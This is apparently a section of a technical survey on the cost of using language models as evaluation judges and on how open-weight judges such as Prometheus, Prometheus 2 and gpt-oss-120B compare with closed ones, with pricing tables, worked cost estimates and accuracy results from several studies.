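In 2023 Kim and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4 to judge four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000, or about 12.5 cents for each of the 16,000 judgments. The same amount of text now costs far less to process, but judges often read and write much more of it, so a single evaluation can still cost thousands of dollars.

### The cost formula and current prices

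Providers charge by the token, with one price for the text a judge reads (input) and a higher one for the text it writes (output). According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, a token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The cost of an evaluation is

calls = items × orderings × repeats

cost = calls × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out)

Here t_in and t_out are the input and output tokens per call, and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. Direct scoring has only one ordering, and each answer from each system counts as an item.

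In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those prices, a judgment with 3,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens costs 12.6 cents, close to the 2023 estimate. The table shows what the same judgment costs at current prices, excluding any hidden reasoning. Its prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's general price list and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

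| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | One judgment | 16,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | $30 / $60 | 12.6 cents | $2,016 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 4.8 cents | $768 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | 2.4 cents | $384 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 1.2 cents | $192 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.06 cents | $9.60 |

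Scoring 100,000 answers would have cost about $12,600 with GPT-4. It would cost $1,200 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $60 with Luna. Luna is slightly cheaper than the hosted version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B, which cost $0.15 and $0.60 in April 2026, so a closed judge is not necessarily more expensive than an open one.

But prices do not always fall. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon on 1 December 2026, when a promotion ended. It will also double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. In April, Norman and colleagues listed the older Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 and $2.50. A team that budgets for a year of judging therefore has to allow for price changes as well as the model's retirement.

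### A worked case

Norman and colleagues' stability test covered 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. Running each one in both orders, three times, takes 14,346 calls per judge. If each call has 1,500 input tokens (about 1,100 words), the total input is 21.5 million tokens. At the April 2026 prices, that would cost about $108 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $3 for hosted gpt-oss-120B.

Norman and colleagues excluded output from their main price comparison because the verdicts were short. This was reasonable for their study, since they had suppressed the judges' reasoning. The next table adds a 100-token verdict to each call, then 1,000 tokens of reasoning, which providers charge for as output.

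| Price, input / output | Input | Verdicts | Reasoning | Total without reasoning | Total with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | $172 | $57 | $574 | $230 | $803 |
| $4 / $20 | $86 | $29 | $287 | $115 | $402 |
| $2 / $10 | $43 | $14 | $143 | $57 | $201 |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | $2.15 | $0.72 | $7.17 | $2.87 | $10.04 |

Input makes up three-quarters of the bill when the judge doesn't use reasoning, but when it does, reasoning alone makes up 71%. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens on all these models, so output costs more in total than input once a judge writes more than 300 tokens per call, a fifth of the number it reads. GPT-4's output tokens cost only twice as much as its input tokens, so its threshold would have been 750.

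Users cannot turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5 or the Gemini 4 models, so for these models the totals without reasoning are lower limits. The amount of reasoning also varies from item to item. Recording the token counts in a pilot of 50 or 100 calls gives a much better cost estimate than the price list.

### Why bills can rise while prices fall

A chat answer may be a few hundred words long, but the record of an AI agent's work can be as long as a book. At $4 per million tokens, reading a 200,000-token record costs 80 cents, compared with 0.6 cents for the 1,500 tokens in the worked case. Some models also have a surcharge for long inputs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the whole request. An input of 272,000 tokens therefore costs $2.72, and one of 273,000 costs $5.46. Anthropic has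 no such surcharge on Claude 4.6 and later models.

More reasoning can cancel a price cut. Claude Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 5, but it also tends to reason more at the same effort level. If it uses 25% more tokens, the two models cost the same.

Developers also pay for the same evaluation many times while they build a model. The research group EleutherAI published 154 saved versions of each of its Pythia models, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Running a $200 evaluation on every version of one model would cost about $31,000.

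Using a judge during training takes even more calls. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. With 5,000 questions, 16 answers to each and three passes, the judge makes 240,000 judgments. At 2.4 cents each, that is $5,760. OpenAI charges the judge model's usual rate for the tokens it uses in this kind of training.

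### The judging bill for PaperBench

PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. It has 8,316 grading criteria, or about 416 per paper. Hugging Face gives these costs for evaluating one agent on the full set:

| | Per paper | All 20 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent, with OpenAI's o1 | $400 | $8,000 |
| Judging with o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 |
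| Judging with o1 | about $830 | about $16,600 |

With o3-mini as the judge, grading makes up about 14% of the total cost of roughly $9,500. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost twice as much as running the agent. The difference is almost entirely due to o1's price per token, which is 13.6 times that of o3-mini.

The $66 works out at 16 cents per criterion. That is more than GPT-4 cost per judgment in 2023, although o3-mini's tokens are far cheaper than GPT-4's were. At $1.10 per million input tokens, 16 cents would pay for up to 144,000 tokens, so the judge probably had to read long material repeatedly. For the same number of tokens, GPT-6.2 Sol would cost between $120 and $150 per paper before any discount.

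By comparison, Norman and colleagues' study produced about 541,000 judgments. The input would have cost about $1,100 if each judgment used 1,500 input tokens and the judgments were spread evenly over the 21 judges. Grading one agent on 20 papers therefore costs more than all of these short comparisons, so the number of judgments is a poor guide to the cost.

OpenAI also made a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which costs $10 per paper to judge, an 85% saving. Part of the saving comes from not running the agents' code, so this version may miss code that looks right but fails when run.

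PaperBench is the only benchmark for which Hugging Face gives a separate judging cost. The $40,000 bill for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine models on nine benchmarks, is for running the agents. Running each combination eight times would raise that bill to about $320,000. Running PaperBench eight times would cost about $10,600 for judging alone, even if the judge graded each attempt only once.

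### What human raters cost

Zheng and colleagues paid their MT-Bench raters about $35 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, each verdict costs $2.92, and one verdict on each of the 2,391 comparisons costs about $7,000. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning would judge each comparison six times for a total of $402, or 17 cents per comparison. A specialist who earns $150 an hour and needs ten minutes per item costs $25 per verdict, not counting the time others spend on recruitment, training and checking.

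The price advantage over human raters is smaller for long material. Grading one PaperBench paper with o3-mini costs $66, which would pay a $35-an-hour rater for less than two hours, hardly enough to check 416 criteria. Grading it with o1 costs $830, which would pay the same rater for almost 24 hours, or more than three minutes per criterion. A person qualified to check the code would probably charge more than $35 an hour, but o1 is not obviously cheaper.

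People still have to check a judge's verdicts, so some of the cost of human raters remains. Three ratings on each of 200 items would cost $1,750 at $2.92 per rating, more than four times the bill for Opus 5.5 in the worked case. The 1,300 labels needed to find about 100 errors at the Singapore study's error rate would cost around $3,800. A team can reuse these labels to check the next judge if they still suit the task, so a forced change of model wastes less money than it may seem to.

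### Running a judge on one's own hardware

With an open-weight judge, a team can pay for machines by the hour instead of paying for tokens. The cost of each judgment then depends on how busy the machines are:

cost per judgment = hourly cost / (judgments per hour at full speed × share of time in use)

An open model with 70 billion parameters just fits on two H100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Hugging Face assumes a price of $2.50 per H100-hour, so the pair costs $5 an hour, or about $3,650 a month. Suppose it can make two short judgments a second, or 7,200 an hour:

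| Share of time in use | Cost per judgment |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.07 cents |
| 50% | 0.14 cents |
| 5% | 1.4 cents |

In April, a hosting company charged $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 3.3 70B, or 0.144 cents for a call with 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The rented machines are cheaper than this only if they are busy almost half the time, which takes about 2.5 million judgments a month. If they are busy only 5% of the time, they cost as much per judgment as GPT-6.2 Sol with 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

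A team can avoid most of the idle time by renting the machines only for the few hours it needs them. At full speed, the worked case would take two hours and cost $10. But someone has to set up the model, check that it runs correctly and fix it when it fails. Five hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour cost as much as about 350,000 judgments from the hosting company.

For most research groups, saving money is a weak reason to run a judge on their own machines. Keeping the same model version and protecting private data are better reasons. A hosted open-weight model is cheap and needs little work, but the hosting company can change how it runs the model.

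### Discounts for batches and repeated text

Judging rarely has to happen immediately, so most evaluations can use batch processing, in which the provider returns the results later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge half price for it, which would reduce the $402 bill for Opus 5.5 to $201 without changing the prompt or the model. OpenAI also takes 30% off for some models if users can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if they can wait up to eight.

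Prompt caching saves money when many calls start with the same text. The provider stores its processed form of that text and charges less to reuse it, but the model still writes a new verdict each time. Response caching returns the old verdict instead, so Norman and colleagues turned it off to make each repeat test the judge again.

On Claude Opus 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.05 times that price. Three identical prompts cost 1.25 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.35 times the price of one, instead of 3 times. If the provider caches prompts as short as those in the worked case, the input cost falls from $86 to $39. The total bill falls by only 12%, from $402 to $354, because most of it pays for reasoning. The discount can be combined with batch processing, but a batch may not run the repeats close enough together to use the stored text.

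Caching helps much more with long documents and many criteria. Suppose a judge checks 416 criteria against the same 100,000 tokens of material, with 500 other tokens in each call. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, the input costs $84 without caching. With caching, it costs less than $5: $0.25 to store the material, $4.15 to use it 415 more times, and $0.42 for the other tokens. The shared material has to come first in the prompt for caching to work. Asking about all the criteria in one call would also avoid rereading the material, but it could change the verdicts, so a team should compare the results of both methods on a sample.

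The price can depend on who the user is and where the data must stay. Anthropic may offer discounts to academic researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10% more on recent models to keep processing in a particular region, which a hospital may need. Google offers some Gemini models free of charge but may use the material users submit to improve its products, so the free service is a poor choice for private test questions.

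### Fewer items and cheaper judges

A smaller test costs proportionally less. In research that Hugging Face reviews, a method called tinyBenchmarks reduced a multiple-choice test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Such large savings are possible when a few questions account for most of the differences between models. The best reduction for tests of AI agents was only 2 to 3.5 times. A small set may also miss differences that matter to a developer looking for particular failures.

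When a team has money for more calls, new items usually improve an average score more than repeats do. If scores vary between items with variance σ_i² and between runs with variance σ_r², the variance of the average over n items and k runs is

σ_i² / n + σ_r² / (n × k)

More items reduce both terms, while more runs reduce only the second. Repeats are still useful when the verdict on each individual item matters.

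A more expensive judge does not always agree better with the labels. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found a kappa of 0.653 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 per million input tokens, and 0.606 for GPT-5.4, which cost $2.50. More elaborate methods can also waste money. In tests by He and colleagues, neither CodeVisionary nor SE-Jury, which both use several AI agents to reach a verdict, consistently improved on the older single judges.

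Another way to save money is to have a cheap judge handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to an expensive judge. The average cost per item is

cheap judge's cost + share passed on × expensive judge's cost

One sign of a hard case is that the cheap judge changes its verdict when the answers swap places. Norman and colleagues did not test such a system, but their JudgeBench figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of pairs. If it never calls a tie, it is right in exactly one of the two orders on each of those pairs. Its overall accuracy was 67.6%, so its accuracy on the other 62%, a, follows from

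0.676 = 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × a

which gives a ≈ 0.78. More than a fifth of its stable verdicts are wrong, and the expensive judge never sees those pairs. The table shows the estimated result of passing only the unstable pairs to Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 95.6% of the time. The costs assume 1,500 input and 100 output tokens per call, both orders and April prices.

| First judge | Share passed on | Cost compared with Opus alone | Estimated loss of accuracy |
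|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 41% | 11 to 13 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 36% | 5 to 9 points |

The smaller loss in each range assumes that Opus is equally accurate on all pairs, and the larger loss assumes that all its errors are on the pairs passed to it. Haiku costs seven times as much per call as GPT-4o-mini, but the combined system costs less with Haiku as the first judge because Haiku passes fewer pairs to Opus.

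On MT-Bench, making the same saving by using GPT-4o-mini alone would lower accuracy by only about 4 points. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 80.9% of comparisons and Opus 4.6 on 84.8%. GPT-4o-mini's input price was 3% of Opus's.

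## Direct comparisons with open judges

In 2023 open models graded much worse than GPT-4, so researchers trained specialised judges to close the gap. By 2026 several general-purpose open-weight models judged as well as most closed ones without special training. The best closed judges still had a clear lead on questions with a correct answer.

### Prometheus

Kim, Shin and colleagues used GPT-4 to write almost all of the training material for Prometheus. They wrote 50 rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 tasks and, for each task, five answers meant to deserve scores of 1 to 5, with feedback explaining each score. This produced 100,000 graded answers, with equal numbers at each score so that the judge would not learn to favour one. The researchers then trained two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, to write the feedback and then the score.

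GPT-4 wrote answers to fit a given score instead of scoring existing answers. When it later graded new answers made the same way, its scores had a correlation of only 0.74 with the intended ones. The larger Prometheus model reached 0.86, so it had learned to recognise the pattern in this material better than GPT-4 could.

In the best-known comparison, the open judge Prometheus had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the cheaper GPT-3.5. But the test contained only 45 answers, each with its own rubric. A 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's correlation therefore runs from about 0.79 to 0.93, so the test could not show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 was better. It also left out coding and mathematics, where the researchers thought GPT-4 would be hard to beat.

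GPT-4 agreed with people more often than Prometheus did on larger collections of human preferences. On 221 pairs that test whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 88.7% of the time and Prometheus 79.2%. On the MT-Bench votes, with ties included, the figures were 63.9% and 57.7%.

Prometheus relies heavily on reference answers, which it did not have in these preference tests. Training the smaller version without them lowered its correlation with the intended scores on new rubrics from 0.85 to 0.63. A team that wants the reported performance therefore has to write a reference answer for every question.

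### Prometheus 2

The first Prometheus could only give scores. To train its successor to compare answers, Kim, Suk and colleagues grouped the five answers to each task into all ten possible pairs and counted the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the winner. GPT-4 wrote a comparison for each of the 200,000 resulting pairs.

Training one model on both formats often made it worse than training it on one. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model, one on each format, and combined their weights. In the simplest version, each weight in the final model is an average:

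θ = α × θ_scoring + (1 − α) × θ_pairwise

Here θ is a weight and α is the share taken from the scoring copy. If a weight is 0.2 in the scoring copy and 0.6 in the pairwise copy, an α of 0.5 gives an average of 0.4. The released models use a more elaborate form of this average.

The larger version, built on the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B, averaged 79.2% accuracy on three sets of human preferences with merging and 75.3% with joint training. Merging two copies trained on the same format did not help, which suggests that training on each format helps with the other. Kim, Suk and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why merging works.

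Prometheus 2 came closer to closed models than the first Prometheus did, but still trailed them. On FLASK, a test with human scores, its correlation with people was 0.555, up from 0.449 for the first Prometheus. GPT-4 reached 0.679 and Claude 3 Opus 0.573. On MT-Bench without ties, Prometheus 2 agreed with people 72.0% of the time and GPT-4 79.9%. Mixtral, the model Prometheus 2 was trained from, scored 71.4% on the same test, so training it as a judge added only 0.6 points.

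Prometheus 2 can only score from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. A team that wants a checklist or a 10-point scale would have to retrain it, whereas a general-purpose closed model can usually follow a description of the format.

### What a judge inherits from its teacher

Anyone can download Prometheus 2 and read the examples it was trained on, but GPT-4 wrote the judgments in those examples. On the FLASK benchmark, Prometheus 2's scores correlated more closely with GPT-4's (0.659) than with people's (0.555). This may be because human scores are noisier, or because Prometheus 2 learned GPT-4's scoring habits.

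If GPT-4 gave too much credit to confident answers, the training examples contain that preference, and a reader would have to notice it in thousands of pieces of plausible feedback. Nobody outside OpenAI can find out where the preference came from. OpenAI has also shut down the versions of GPT-4 involved, so researchers can no longer test them for it. A judge trained on GPT-4's feedback may also favour systems trained on GPT-4's output, as in the preference leakage that Li and colleagues measured.

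Developers can rely less on closed models as teachers. Salesforce trained its FARE judges, described in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), on 2.5 million samples using rejection sampling. In this method, a model writes many judgments and the developers train it only on the ones that pass a check, such as whether the verdict matches a known label. The model can then write its own explanations, but the developers still need labels, and if those come from a closed model, they are still relying on it.

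### Open and closed judges on the same labels

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026, including eight open-weight models. The table shows the open models' kappas, with the best closed result on each benchmark for comparison.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best closed judge | 0.511 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.898 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
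| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 |

On human preferences, DeepSeek V3.2 came third of the 21, with a kappa 0.025 below Gemini's. With 2,391 comparisons, the standard error of each kappa is roughly 0.015, so this difference is weak evidence that Gemini is better.

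On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Kimi K2.5 was wrong on 13.6% of the pairs for which it chose an answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 4.4%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and a team that uses a judge to check mathematics or code would notice it.

However, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were the only closed judges to beat Kimi on JudgeBench. The open judges Kimi, MiniMax and gpt-oss-120B all did better than the other ten closed judges, including GPT-5.4. Whether a judge is closed is therefore a poor guide to how well it checks answers. The study did not test the judges with full reasoning, which might change the order.

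*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared newer models on 5,003 rubric questions that people had already answered. The closed judges were GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The open-weight judges included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Perplexity's Decider, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. The table shows how often each judge's verdict exactly matched the human one on six of the nine sets.

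| What the judge rated | Decider | DeepSeek | Luna | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 80.3% | 79.2% | 77.8% | 76.1% |
| Chatbot replies about health | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% |
| Essays by language learners | 47.1% | 15.0% | 14.1% | 29.8% |
| Whole conversations | 41.1% | 46.9% | 46.7% | 56.9% |
| Assistant replies | 63.1% | 46.8% | 39.2% | 54.6% |
| Answers to everyday questions | 69.5% | 65.0% | 71.6% | 67.4% |

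Across the nine sets, the Decider was significantly better than the two closed judges in six of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in four. It was also far cheaper to run than either.

The Decider's largest leads are less meaningful than they seem. On the assistant replies, a program that always gave the same score would be right 60.0% of the time. On the essays, the other judges tended to score lower than people did, so the Decider may have led mainly because its score for an average essay was closer to the raters'. This closeness is still useful to anyone who needs the scores themselves.

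On specialised tasks, the strongest closed models can be the worst judges. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), judges checked whether models had correctly translated English requirements into a formal language. An open Llama model agreed most with people, and the newest and strongest closed models agreed least.

The stricter judges penalised faithful paraphrases, which the proprietary translation systems produced more often than the open ones. The open systems scored higher under these judges, but the two groups tied under Llama. Adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected this, because the strictness lowered the proprietary systems' scores more.

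### Small local judges

A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters runs on a good desktop computer, so it is cheap to use and the material it judges stays in-house. But small judges can be consistent and still be wrong. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement with its own earlier verdicts, at 0.992, but also the strongest position bias.

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) tested two such judges on 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every answer three times with the same rubric.

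| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama was more consistent than Qwen, but its scores were further from the human scores. In mathematics, Llama's correlation with the human scores was 0.03 and Qwen's was 0.51, while on factual questions both were around 0.6 or higher.

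Human disagreement cannot explain the weak results, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. That is very high for a 100-point scale, and people agree much less on most judging tasks. Tiwari did not run a closed judge on the same answers, and both judges date from 2024, so the study does not show how far small local models now trail closed ones.

### The Together AI result

Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (February 2026) reports an accuracy of 62.63% for a tuned version of the open model gpt-oss-120B and 61.62% for GPT-5.2, a leading closed judge. Together AI sells the tuning, evaluation and hosting services that it used for the experiment, and it cites the result in an announcement for its evaluation service.

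The test had 297 items, so the lead is only three correct verdicts, 186 against 183. The standard error of each accuracy is about 2.8 points, nearly three times the difference. Tuning raised gpt-oss-120B from 57.91% to 62.63%, which only matched the untuned accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Tuning lowered Qwen's accuracy to 61.28%.

The tuned model also had an advantage because Together AI trained it, but not GPT-5.2, on examples from RewardBench 2, the benchmark that supplied the test items. Together AI kept the training and test examples separate. The comparison is a fair test of what a team can gain by tuning on its own labelled data, but it does not show that gpt-oss-120B is the better judge in general.

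The scoring rule mattered more than any of this. Together AI ran each comparison in both orders and counted a tie as a failure. GPT-5.2 had 71 ties and chose the wrong answer 43 times, for 114 failures. The untuned Qwen had 48 ties and chose the wrong answer 63 times, for 111 failures. With ties left out, however, GPT-5.2 was right 81% of the time and Qwen 75%. Which model is the better judge depends on whether a tie does as much harm as a wrong verdict.

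### How trained judges age

A trained judge learns from the answers of existing models and then grades the answers of later ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They divided nine answering models into a weaker, mostly older group that solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems and a stronger group that solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A verdict counted only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders.

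Researchers trained three open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using three methods for each. All nine judges that learned from weaker models' answers were less accurate on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

The decline probably came from the mismatch between training and test, not from the stronger models' mistakes being harder to spot. Of the nine judges trained on the stronger models' answers, eight were more accurate on these than on the weaker models' answers.

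Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Accuracy on the older answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. A team can also continue training the old judge instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues tested this with one training method, and the drop on stronger answers shrank from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points.

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. The judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. Accuracy measured on familiar questions will therefore overstate how well a trained judge performs when the test set changes.

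Singh and colleagues' main experiments include no closed judges, so they do not show whether a general-purpose closed model loses accuracy more slowly. They do show that a judge kept for years may become less accurate on the newer answers it is needed to judge, even though its verdicts on old answers stay the same.

### Panels of judges

A majority vote of several cheap open judges might replace one expensive closed judge if the open judges rarely made the same mistakes. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

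Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a real panel adds. Five of its nine judges were open-weight models and four were closed. They decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority verdict of 100 people. The number of effective votes is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine votes, and if φ is 1, they count as one. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

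| Data set | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI, a related task with two labels | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |

The open-weight Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel of nine would have been right on about 94% of the MNLI items. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy did little to bring the panel's actual accuracy closer to that figure, even with the correct labels available. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but the label they agreed on was wrong for about 29 of those.

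A panel can do worse than its best member partly because judges share errors, and partly because weaker judges can outvote a better one. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two are right 75% of the time, all independently. The majority is then right 90% of the time, the same as the best judge alone. If the two weaker judges share some of their errors, the panel does worse than the best judge, because the weaker two are more often wrong together and outvote it when it is right.

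But a team needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. Verga and colleagues recommended panels of smaller models in a 2024 paper, and Kohli says they reached a more favourable conclusion because they compared panels with the average judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel also reduces the effect of one model's preference for its own answers.

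Mixing open and closed judges does not make their errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the Decider's most confident wrong verdicts and found that the other judges repeated them 86.5% of the time, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. They also had the Decider pass its uncertain cases to another judge. This raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points over the best single judge, even when they used the human labels to choose those cases.

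### What open weights change

Open weights make a judge only partly transparent. A team can read the probability of every possible verdict, study the model's internal calculations and confirm that it has the right file, but the training data usually remain unknown. Perplexity has disclosed the data it used to train the Decider, but this does not reveal what the underlying Qwen model was trained on before. None of the direct comparisons above includes a judge whose complete training data are public, so they do not show how much accuracy would be lost with full transparency.

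The maker of an open judge may still have a stake in the result, as OpenAI would if gpt-oss-120B graded OpenAI's products, but outsiders can repeat the evaluation.

Open weights solve the problem of uncontrolled versions better than they solve the other problems with closed judges, provided that the team also stores the software and settings. A team that runs the model on its own machines can also choose the temperature and seed, and can process one request at a time to avoid the variation that comes from sharing a server.

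A fixed version also has a fixed severity, though that severity may be wrong, as it was for Llama 3.3 on Sunkavalli's essays. The team decides when to accept the shift in severity that comes with a new version, and a correction based on human-scored anchors remains valid as long as the task and answers stay similar.

The cheapest closed judges cost about as much as hosted open ones, so an open judge is not always cheaper. A team needs human labels to choose between the two, and those labels cost the same for either kind. If an open and a closed judge differ by 5 points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of items, the team needs about 320 human-labelled items for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is slightly more than Together AI had in its test.
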